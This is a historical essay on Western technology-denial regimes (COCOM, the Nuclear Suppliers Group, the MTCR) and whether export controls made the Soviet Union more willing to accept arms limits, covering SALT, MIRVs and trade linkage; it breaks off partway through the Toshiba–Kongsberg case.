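# How technology denial changed rivals' later willingness to accept arms limits

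## What technology denial is and how it could change a rival's interest in arms limits

Technology denial is a policy of refusing to sell a technology to a particular state or share it with that state. If only one supplier refuses, a determined buyer will usually look for another, so governments have tended to organise denial in groups. Since 1949 such groups, and sometimes the United States by itself, have withheld computers, machine tools, missile parts and nuclear equipment from rivals and from states they distrusted. Since October 2022 the United States has also denied China the advanced processors used to train large AI models.

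Suppliers that deny a state technology often also want arms limits with it, meaning negotiated restrictions on a state's own weapons, tests, exports or related technology. The United States kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union while bargaining with it over missiles. The refusals might have made Moscow more willing to bargain, less willing, or made no difference, and few people have asked which. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) reviewed export controls during and after the Cold War in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, and noted that the effect of today's denial on later cooperation with China and Russia has received little attention.

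### The supplier regimes

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on a common control list and rules. COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the first of the three that matter most here. The United States, Britain and France led the talks that settled its framework in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, and it began work on 1 January 1950. Its original members were those three, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) puts the final membership at seventeen, after Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. The best account of COCOM's daily work is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a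 research agency of the US Congress. The agency's analysts doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing.

COCOM kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The first two caused little dispute, but members fought for decades over the industrial list, which covered dual-use items (civilian goods with military potential, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers). They embargoed some of these goods outright, sold others only up to a quota, and sold the rest on condition that the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958.

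A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask its government to seek an exception. Representatives of COCOM's members met weekly in Paris to consider the requests, and a single objection was enough to block a sale. They seldom objected. In 1977 they turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had opposed 30 of those 31. The number of refusals probably understates how restrictive the system was, since firms had little reason to apply for sales they expected to lose. COCOM had no power to punish anyone, and a member could go ahead after a refusal by pleading national interest, though a State Department official counted only about a dozen such cases in 30 years.

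COCOM covered China as well as the Soviet bloc, and for a time treated China more harshly. The Office of Technology Assessment says this harsher treatment ended in 1957, while Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, says it ended in 1972, when Washington was seeking Beijing's support against Moscow. By 1983 COCOM classed China as a "friendly, nonaligned country" and had relaxed its rules accordingly. COCOM's members dissolved it in 1994, and scholars still dispute how far it held the Soviet Union back.

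The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. The Soviet Union was at the time also the main target of another export control regime. The NSG now has 48 participating governments, including China since 2004.

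The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List, first published in 1978, covers reactors, nuclear material, and plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The sale of a listed item "triggers" a demand for safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Since 1992 a buyer without a recognised nuclear arsenal has had to accept safeguards on its entire nuclear programme. The group added a dual-use list the same year, after Iraq was found to have used ordinary industrial imports in a secret weapons programme. When a national licensing office refuses an export, it tells the other governments, which then consult it before approving the same sale to the same buyer (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The group itself neither approves nor blocks exports, and nobody checks whether its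 participants apply the rules.

Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States established the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, according to FAS's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Chronology*. Since 1992 it has also covered missiles for chemical and biological weapons. It has 35 members, including Russia (1995) and India (2016). China's application stalled because members worried about its missile sales.

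Category I of the MTCR's list covers complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg over 300 km, along with their major subsystems, such as engines and guidance sets. Members review any request to export these with a "strong presumption of denial" and may never export the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, which each government licenses case by case. As in the NSG, a member that has refused a sale notifies the others, and they consult it before offering the same item. According to the MTCR's own account, it has no means of verifying compliance.

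None of the three regimes is a treaty, so their members owe each other no legal duty. The denied state has signed nothing and has no vote on the list, whereas arms limits need the consent of the state they bind. The regimes also differ in what would end the denial. Ford stresses that COCOM served a contest with a rival bloc, while the NSG was meant to keep additional states from getting nuclear weapons. A state outside the nuclear rules can, at least in principle, gain access to the technology by accepting safeguards. COCOM offered no such standard bargain. China obtained relief in the 1980s because it was useful against Moscow, and it gave up no weapons in return.

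### What counts as willingness

"Willing to accept limits" covers attitudes that commit a government to very different degrees, and agreeing to talk commits it least. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* rightly treats openness to a deal in principle as a condition that comes before any technical question of enforcement. But a weaker state can also open talks to gain time while it builds weapons, so its participation is poor evidence that it will sign an agreement.

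Seeking limits on a technology in which the other side leads is close to self-interest. John Maurer of the US Air Force's Air University, whose study is introduced in NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, advises Washington not to limit military technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. An essay in War on the Rocks describes American leaders doing much the same in the Cold War, racing where they were ahead and seeking limits where the Soviet Union was strong. A lagging state has good reason to propose a ban on whatever it cannot build. Denial may well make such proposals more frequent without making the state more willing to give anything up.

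A state that accepts limits on its own weapons shows a more demanding kind of willingness, because it must stop tests it wanted to run, scrap missiles it has paid for, or let foreign inspectors into its plants. Evidence that a state accepted such limits should count most.

An export pledge, a promise not to sell certain weapons or technology to others, should be counted separately from an arms limit. A government that makes one may lose money and influence, but its own arsenal stays the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*, for example, the implied trade in 1993 was that Russia would stop selling arms to certain countries and the United States would end its technology embargo. That idea led to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, COCOM's looser successor. By Ford's account, Russia joined after agreeing not to sell plutonium reprocessing equipment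 to Iran. The prospect of Western technology seems to have had some effect, but it did not limit any of Russia's own weapons.

### How denial could push in either direction

Most simply, technology denial could make a rival more willing to accept arms limits by raising the cost of the arms race. A state that cannot buy a machine tool or a chip has to develop, copy or smuggle it, which makes each weapon more expensive. Denial could also worsen the position the state expects to hold in ten years, so that a treaty fixing today's balance becomes more attractive. Finally, suppliers can offer to lift the controls in exchange for arms limits. Diplomats call this linkage, which means making progress in one area depend on behaviour in another.

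Linkage works only if the suppliers are willing to bargain over their controls. Washington did so in its 1993 offer to Russia, and Lind and Mastanduno describe it using controls as "carrots or sticks" in response to Soviet behaviour. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* therefore goes too far when it maintains that the United States traditionally never treated its export controls as bargaining chips. The denied state must also believe that the controls, once lifted, will stay lifted. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued in June 2026 that using controls to win trade concessions, as Washington has, or imposing and withdrawing them abruptly, as Beijing has, erodes the trust that cooperation depends on.

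Technology denial can also make a rival less willing to accept arms limits. A state that signs while it is behind may be agreeing to stay behind, so it may prefer to catch up and negotiate at parity, meaning rough equality in the weapons under discussion. A denied state that is losing ground could therefore seek limits before its position worsens or wait until it catches up. The choice depends on whether its leaders think they can recover the lost ground, and how soon.

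Self-supply, a denied state's own production of what it can no longer buy, directly affects that state's interest in arms limits. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that denial has slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and has spurred development at home. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) goes further and suggests that the main effect may be to speed up alternatives and leave the target stronger in the long run. However, a home-built substitute can also be late, expensive and worse than the import. Once it is good enough, suppliers can no longer use denial to slow the arms race or offer to lift it in exchange for arms limits.

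Unequal rules also breed resentment. Developing countries have long complained that the NSG hampers their access to nuclear energy. Reitmann finds the complaint poorly supported, because UN reviews in 2022 found no evidence of undue harm to peaceful trade and EU governments refused only 0.04% of the bloc's exports on export-control grounds that year. But a government can resent a rule that hardly affects its trade if the rule treats it as a second-class state, and that resentment may make it less willing to accept other rules written by the same suppliers.

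Denial can also cut contacts between rivals and reward secrecy, which makes arms limits harder to negotiate and verify as well as less attractive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but the same monitoring can show an enemy where to strike. They believe Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected Washington to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. A state that relies on smuggled parts has another reason to keep inspectors out, since they might find its suppliers.

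Their model puts several of these effects in one line. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which depends on the cost of a round of secret arming (k), the chance that the round succeeds (λ), and the difference between the state's prospects once armed (W) and its prospects if the deal collapses (V). On the left, S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, τ is the chance that the other side's own intelligence detects a failed attempt, and δ discounts the future. The following effects assume that the other terms stay fixed. Denial raises k, and worse home-made weapons lower W. Both changes reduce the temptation to cheat and make a deal easier. Greater secrecy lowers τ, so a deal can fail even though the temptation is no stronger. Self-supply brings k back down. A lower λ has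 mixed effects, since it makes cheating less promising but also means that more attempts fail and can be detected only by intelligence.

### A worked illustration

A simpler hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose a state accepts an arms limit if avoiding the cost of racing is worth more to it than the position it could gain by racing.

| Stage | Gain in position from racing | Cost of racing | Cost minus gain | Decision |
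|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 20 | 15 | −5 | Refuses |
| Effective denial | 5 | 25 | +20 | Accepts |
| Own factories built | 20 | 10 | −10 | Refuses |

Before denial, the state can buy what it needs, and racing is worth the money. Effective denial raises the price and leaves the state with inferior weapons, so the limit becomes attractive. Once the state's own factories are running, the gain from racing returns to 20. The remaining cost is only 10, less than before denial, because the state has already spent the money for the factories and can't recover it by signing a treaty. The state is therefore less willing to accept the limit than it was before denial.

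A government that expects to have the factories soon may refuse a treaty even in the middle stage. If the figures are yearly amounts and the treaty on offer lasts ten years, with denial effective for the first t of them, racing loses 20 in each of those t years and gains 10 in each of the others, for a total of 100 − 30t. The state should sign if it expects denial to hold for more than three and a third years, and refuse if it expects to break out sooner. Suppliers who want a treaty would have to offer it early and convince the other side that the controls will last.

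The calculation leaves out the denying state, which is a serious omission. A state that spends 25 to gain 5 has reason to stop racing with or without a treaty. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which a state would not arm even without a deal, because nobody would then need one. Suppliers may likewise see little to negotiate about while denial is working, and by the time it fails the other side has lost interest.

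### Why cause is hard to establish

Technology denial rarely changes without other conditions changing too. COCOM's list tripled during the Korean War, and the United States pressed its partners for tighter controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Either crisis would have damaged arms talks even without an embargo, so comparing strict years with lax ones partly measures the crisis's effect. Economic trouble creates the same problem, because a failing economy makes an arms race harder to afford, as denial does. Lind and Mastanduno find it difficult to separate COCOM's effect on the Soviet technological lag from that of an economy bad at absorbing the technology it did obtain. Leadership can also change at the same time, and Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a leadership transition or social unrest can itself make agreements between adversaries possible.

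Suppliers also do not choose at random which states to deny. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that almost all the licences its participants have refused were for countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Those countries had already declined the limits on offer, so they would look less willing than other states even if denial had no effect. COCOM's selection created the opposite bias. Its main target was the Soviet Union, whose missiles Washington most needed to limit, so the major superpower treaties were bound to involve a denied state. Causation can also run in reverse, when suppliers relax their controls to reward a state that has already accepted limits. And because arms control is rare between any two rivals, a denied state's failure to sign is, by itself, weak evidence that denial made it less willing.

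The next step is to compare cases closely, asking the same questions of each. What did the suppliers withhold? Did denial delay the weapon or make it more expensive, given that it rarely prevents one outright? Did the state later accept talks, a ban on the other side's best technology, a cut in its own forces, or only an export pledge? How long did that take, and had the state built its own supply by then? What else could explain the outcome, such as a new leader, an easing threat, a shortage of money, or parity with its rival? This last question is usually the hardest to answer, and a case in which denial coincided with one of these other changes can support only a weak conclusion.

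## The Soviet Union under COCOM, 1946–1979: embargo, trade and the first missile limits

The United States withheld nuclear technology before COCOM existed. The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign government, even Britain's, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. That summer the United States also proposed the first serious plan to limit nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union therefore had to judge an offer of arms limits from the only country that had the bomb, which would not tell others how to make it.

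The Baruch Plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in which a State Department committee and its scientific advisers proposed an international authority to control uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. They left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working.

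Five days after Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and surrendered its own programme while the Americans still had the weapons and the know-how.

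The American monopoly on the bomb mattered more to the Soviet refusal than the McMahon Act's secrecy rules did, because Stalin would not sign an agreement that left the Soviet Union without a bomb. He had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, a year before the act, and his spies had already obtained much of the design that Soviet scientists tested in August 1949.

### What the embargo held back

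COCOM's members denied the Soviet bloc computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. Lind and Mastanduno judge that the embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the members had settled on a fairly narrow list of militarily important goods. It weakened in the 1970s, as governments asked for many more exceptions and the Soviet Union got better at evading the rules.

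Some of those methods were legal. Soviet officials read Western technical literature, sent delegations to conferences and bought whatever the list allowed. The KGB handled the illegal methods, and in 1963 it set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and help the country make integrated circuits. Its agents bribed customs officers, worked inside Western firms and set up dummy companies. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

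Other equipment reached the Soviet Union because US officials missed its military use. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed five seismic systems for oil exploration, with a fast type of processor that could also help to hunt submarines. The General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, found in *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) that reviewers at every level had missed this use, although the trade press had reported it two years earlier.

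Computers were the best-known case of copying. Between 1967 and 1972 Soviet engineers worked hard to copy IBM's System/360. Smugglers took one apart, packed it into many suitcases and brought it in through Poland. The engineers then moved on to its successor, the 370. At one point the Soviet bloc was making an estimated 180 mainframes a year. IBM had begun delivering the 360 in 1965, so the first copies were already old designs when they left the factory.

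Estimates of what the embargo achieved are few and rough. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, put the American lead in electronics at about two to five years and said that controls had contributed to it. He was judging his own programme, and he did not say how much they had contributed. Soon afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let Soviet engineers apply integrated circuits to weapons faster than expected. A later Pentagon study put the lead in microelectronics in the mid-1970s at 10 to 12 years, which is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure. Philip Hanson, the economist whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

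Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economic system was the larger cause of the lag. The country had excellent engineers and reasonable access to Western technology, but its factory managers gained little from taking a risk on a new process, and its military and civilian industries seldom learned from each other. By the time engineers had reproduced a Western plant, Western firms had developed newer ones. Lind and Mastanduno's most persuasive evidence comes from the chemical industry, where the Soviet Union bought Western plants but failed to develop the technology further. The managers of one plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

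Even if their argument is right, the embargo mattered. An economy that is bad at developing substitutes suffers more when it cannot buy the original, and the Soviet Union copied old machines partly because it could not buy new ones. The embargo and the economy's own weaknesses probably reinforced each other. Still, if the Soviet economy would have lagged anyway, the embargo added perhaps a few years to its lag in electronics. It did not hold back the number of missiles, which was the first thing the superpowers agreed to limit.

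### Why missile talks waited for parity

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the production of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Raymond Garthoff, later a member of the American delegation to the missile talks, told the National Security Archive that the proposal was "not an entirely serious" one. The United States was far ahead, and its officials expected Moscow to refuse.

The United States tried again in December 1966, when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, persuaded President Johnson to ask whether both sides would forgo anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. Moscow replied cautiously that the talks should cover offensive weapons too, then avoided specifics throughout 1967. Soviet diplomats cited the Vietnam War, but Garthoff thinks the main reason was that the Soviet Union was still far from matching American numbers.

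They soon did. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) summarises an American official's memorandum that put the Soviet total at 900 in 1968 and forecast between 1,100 and 1,500 by 1970. With rough equality in view, Moscow agreed in 1968 to begin talks. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August and the change of president in Washington delayed them until November 1969, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki. Even in May 1969 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was asking whether the new administration would accept parity or insist on superiority.

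The Soviet Union reached parity in launchers despite the embargo, with rockets that its own industry could build. This counts against the view that technology denial pushed Moscow to negotiate. Soviet leaders had turned down a freeze when they were behind, but they should have wanted one if the embargo had made the launcher race unaffordable. Cost seems to have mattered more in missile defence. Stephan Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), a history based mainly on American records, finds that the Soviet side wanted an ABM ban to avoid an expensive race, but it does not connect that expense with COCOM.

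### The 1970 exchange on MIRVs

When the talks began, the United States was still clearly ahead in one technology, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV). A MIRV is one of several warheads that ride on a single missile and then fly to separate targets. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968, and by June 1969 it had made seven flights with land-based missiles and planned 21 more over the following year, while the Soviet Union had tested none.

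Timing was crucial because satellites and radar could observe flight tests but could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. As long as one side had not tested the weapon, a ban on testing would keep that side from getting a reliable version, and the other could check compliance from a distance. After both had tested it, only inspectors at the missile sites could confirm that neither had deployed it, and the Soviet government rejected such inspections as too intrusive.

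In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the US delegation, proposed a "Stop Where We Are" agreement that would have banned both MIRVs and ABMs and frozen the number of missiles. President Nixon forbade him to present it. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw MIRVs as the way to keep an advantage now that the Soviet Union was catching up in launchers. At Helsinki neither delegation raised the subject. In March 1970 *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a State Department memorandum, still urged the administration to keep the option of a MIRV ban open and find out what Moscow thought.

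When the talks moved to Vienna in April 1970, the United States offered a ban, and the Soviet delegation responded with its own version. In December an advisory committee under John McCloy, a former senior official, suggested a third version, which Nixon never proposed to the Soviets.

| | US offer, April 1970 | Soviet counter-offer, 1970 | McCloy committee, December 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | No ban | Ban |
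| Production | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| On-site inspection | Yes | No | No |

Each government's proposal allowed the step it still needed. The Americans had almost finished testing, and their offer would have let them keep making and storing warheads. An American participant in the talks told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the United States could have built up "thousands and thousands" of MIRVs quite legally while the Soviet Union could not even test one. The American delegation asked for permission to add a ban on production, and the White House refused. The Soviet version would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and Washington would have had no way to know whether Soviet factories were producing MIRVs.

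Kieninger concludes that the White House designed its offer of a MIRV ban to fail. Nixon needed to propose a ban because Congress wanted one, but he and Kissinger added on-site inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse them. The offer also came with a demand to cut 100 launchers a year for seven years, which would have fallen most heavily on missiles the Soviet Union had just built.

Even a fairer ban would have disadvantaged Moscow more than Washington. Garthoff told the National Security Archive that if both sides had stopped testing in 1970 and the agreement had later collapsed, the United States could have deployed a proven weapon at once, while the Soviet Union would have had to start its tests almost from the beginning. He called accepting that position a "great sacrifice". Like the Baruch Plan, the agreement would have preserved a lead that the other side expected to close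 within a few years.

The McCloy committee thought a deal was still possible. On 13 November 1970 the Soviet delegation repeated its offer, and on 1 December the committee urged Nixon to combine it with a ban on flight tests, which American intelligence could monitor without inspectors. While the two sides negotiated, the United States would pause its deployment and the Soviet Union its tests. The committee warned in its letter that recent flights of the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile, looked like the start of a real MIRV programme. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that he doubted Moscow was serious, since its negotiators had been "extremely coy" when Americans probed them. He added that the Soviet MIRV programme had advanced and that deployment might already have begun.

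Whether Soviet leaders would have accepted a ban is still disputed. Kissinger wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the Soviets had ignored American hints about one. The participant who spoke to WGBH said senior Soviet officials had told him their government would have agreed to stop testing, despite the American lead. Garthoff, who talked with Soviet negotiators at the time and after the Soviet Union ended, came to think that Soviet leaders had not decided because nobody had forced them to. His account is the most believable of the three. The case that Washington made no serious offer is strong, and without such an offer nobody can tell how willing the Soviets were.

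### What Soviet MIRVs cost both sides

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted each country to two missile defence sites. A five-year Interim Agreement froze launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missiles to the American 1,054 and allowing it up to 950 missiles on modern submarines. Neither agreement limited MIRVs. The Americans accepted lower numbers because their missiles carried more warheads, about 5,900 to the Soviet 3,700 by the administration's count.

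Moscow also gave up the option of building more land-based missiles. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office conceded that the Soviets might not have planned to build more, but pointed out that they could no longer do so for five years without breaking the agreement. The United States had no plans to add any. The office expected critics to object, among other things, that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the Americans could not catch up in launchers.

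The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Washington now wanted the limits it had avoided. *SALT MIRV Limitations*, a 1973 memorandum from Kissinger to Nixon, set out several options, and Nixon chose a freeze on land-based MIRVs. The freeze would leave the United States with the 350 it expected to have and the Soviet Union with none. In return, Moscow could keep its larger number of missiles. Brezhnev flatly rejected the idea in May. Kissinger privately admitted that the American position was so cynical that he was embarrassed to put it forward.

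An offer of unequal limits in March 1974 also failed, because Brezhnev insisted that both sides have the same number of MIRVs. That November, in Vladivostok, he and President Ford agreed on a common ceiling of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs. Brezhnev also stopped demanding compensation for American nuclear aircraft based in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union had thus rejected a freeze in 1973 that would have left it without MIRVs, then accepted a limit on its MIRVs in 1974, the year it began to deploy them. The ceiling was high enough to allow a large build-up, so it is weaker evidence of willingness to accept arms limits than a cut to an existing force would have been.

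Both countries were worse off for the delay. A missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so each side had more reason to fire first in a crisis. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its deterrent in silos than the United States did, as the McCloy committee had pointed out. Paul Nitze, a SALT negotiator, campaigned on the danger that American Minuteman missiles would soon be vulnerable. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, notes that MIRVs helped push both arsenals past 10,000 warheads (*Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*, Arms Control Wonk, 2016). After Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered the consequences more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon does not believe him, arguing that everyone involved understood the consequences at the time.

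The American case for MIRVs had some merit. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later defended them as a cheap way to counter a growing Soviet force when Congress was hostile to military spending. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks. But Laird's defence did not address the objection that Moscow would soon have MIRVs too.

### The ball-bearing grinders

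If COCOM had helped to keep the Soviet Union behind in MIRVs, looser controls might have helped it catch up. Critics of détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s, made this charge about one export. In 1972 the Commerce Department licensed the Bryant company to sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding tiny, very precise ball bearings, which are used in many products, including missile guidance systems. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, says the Soviets eventually imported 164 of the machines and calls them critical to guiding missiles with MIRVs. Lind and Mastanduno also say the sale "likely" helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

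The licensing record supports the critics in one respect. In 1961 the United States revoked similar licences because of the military risk. GAO found that all the officials reviewing the case in 1972 knew the machines could, and probably would, relieve a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. Four months before the approval, the interagency committee had voted unanimously to refuse, and the White House received that advice just before Nixon left for the Moscow summit. Officials reopened the case after he returned.

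They justified the sale by saying that the Soviets could buy equivalent machines elsewhere. A Commerce Department technician visited a Swiss manufacturer, saw Swiss and American grinders working side by side, and judged them comparable "without reservation". An attempt to bring such machines under COCOM's controls had already failed. Yet Nixon's policy forbade officials to use foreign availability to justify exports that would contribute significantly to Soviet weapons, and the Pentagon dropped its objection without asking whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling.

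The dates weaken the claim that the grinders gave Moscow its MIRVs. The McCloy committee saw signs of a Soviet programme in 1970, two years before the licences, and Soviet engineers were flight-testing MIRVs about a year after them. A factory would have needed time to install the machines, produce bearings and build them into guidance systems. The grinders can hardly have started the programme, though they could have made later missiles more accurate or easier to mass-produce. If the Swiss would have sold similar machines, refusing the licences might have changed little.

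The grinders were one of several such exports that year. In March 1972, two months before the summit, Nixon overrode the Defense and Commerce departments and withdrew American objections to a sale of integrated circuit technology to Poland, the first export of that technology to the Soviet bloc. Commerce also licensed advanced milling machines for the Soviet truck plant on the Kama River. According to GAO, licensing officials understood throughout the 1970s that the White House favoured trade with Moscow as a tool of foreign policy. The relaxation and the first missile limits came together because the same president wanted both, so their timing is weak evidence that either one produced the other.

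### Trade as an inducement

Kissinger hoped that trade would change Soviet behaviour over time. He wrote that it might "leaven the autarkic tendencies of the Soviet system" and make political relations more stable (quoted in *The Farewell Dossier*, 2008, on Bill Totten's blog). The Congressional Research Service (1973) saw the May 1972 summit as the moment when the two governments linked diplomacy with economics. In October 1972 they signed a trade agreement under which the Soviet Union would settle its remaining debts from the Second World War. In return, the United States would offer government-backed credit and charge the same low tariffs on Soviet goods as on goods from most other countries.

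The tariff promise needed the approval of Congress. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik added an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 that denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. They were chiefly concerned with Soviet Jews. Congress also capped new loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million. Ford signed the act on 3 January 1975, and within two weeks Moscow had rejected the trade agreement on those terms. Kissinger, who opposed the amendment, pointed out in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that Jewish emigration in 1975 was less than 40 per cent of the 1973 figure.

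Soviet leaders kept negotiating after this, which suggests they had not been accepting missile limits in exchange for trade. Kieninger attributes the stall in the talks in 1975 mainly to two weapons, the Soviet Backfire bomber and American cruise missiles, and hardly mentions trade. Moscow had already kept arms talks separate from other disputes. In 1969 Nixon tried to make the opening of SALT depend on Soviet help in Vietnam, and Dobrynin replied that he saw no direct connection. The Moscow summit went ahead in 1972 even though the war in Vietnam was escalating.

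The test is limited, however, because Moscow lost tariff concessions and loans in 1975 while COCOM's members kept granting many exceptions and Western Europe kept trading. A full return to the embargo of the early 1950s might have provoked a different response. The episode does show that Soviet interest in SALT did not depend on the tariff concessions and loans.

American officials kept trying to use technology as an inducement. Lind and Mastanduno describe State Department officials who wanted to ease controls to win Soviet agreement on arms. President Carter's staff preferred "conditioned flexibility", which meant restricting exports that COCOM allowed, such as oil exploration equipment and ordinary computers, when Moscow behaved badly. In 1978 Carter restricted exports to protest the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. Exporters complained of "light switch" diplomacy, and COCOM's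 other members refused to turn the committee into a political instrument.

Carter and Brezhnev nevertheless signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna in June 1979. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and no more than 1,200 could be missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger complained that Brezhnev had earlier offered a limit on missiles with MIRVs that was 200 lower, and he blamed American domestic quarrels for the missed chance. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed, so it would have had to dismantle about 250 to get down to 2,250. The United States had fewer and could have met the limit largely by scrapping bombers already in storage.

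Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside, and it never voted on the treaty. That month he also suspended licences for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union and began pressing COCOM's other members to tighten the embargo.

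## The Soviet Union in the 1980s: the microelectronics gap, missile defence and the INF and START treaties

In 1980 COCOM's other members gave Carter part of what he wanted by agreeing to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions for embargoed goods. Exceptions had been the easiest legal way round the list in the 1970s, and the "no exceptions" rule lasted until 1989. President Reagan's administration went further, and in 1981 American customs officers began a large operation against illegal exports. The next year COCOM's members held their first high-level meeting since the 1950s, and in 1984 they agreed new rules for computers, software and telephone exchanges. Meanwhile, Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's Directorate T, had given French intelligence several thousand documents on what the directorate was collecting and who was doing it. Western governments used them to expel many of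 its agents.

The allies did not support every American restriction on trade with the Soviet Union. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments told them to honour their contracts, and he gave up within months.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, and negotiated most of START I, which cut its long-range warheads by about 40 per cent. Historians have good evidence that the technology gap alarmed Soviet leaders, but it is much harder to show that COCOM's export controls caused the gap or that the alarm led Moscow to sign. The link between technology denial and arms limits is therefore hard to establish, even though it looks stronger here than in any other case.

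### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The most notorious breach of the tightened embargo concerned submarines. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard eight large computer-controlled milling machines. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controllers. COCOM embargoed machines that could move a cutting tool along more than two axes at once. Some of Toshiba Machine's used nine, enough to shape quieter submarine propeller blades, so the firm told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting simpler machines. Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the sale, exposed the scheme in a letter to COCOM in Paris in December 1985.

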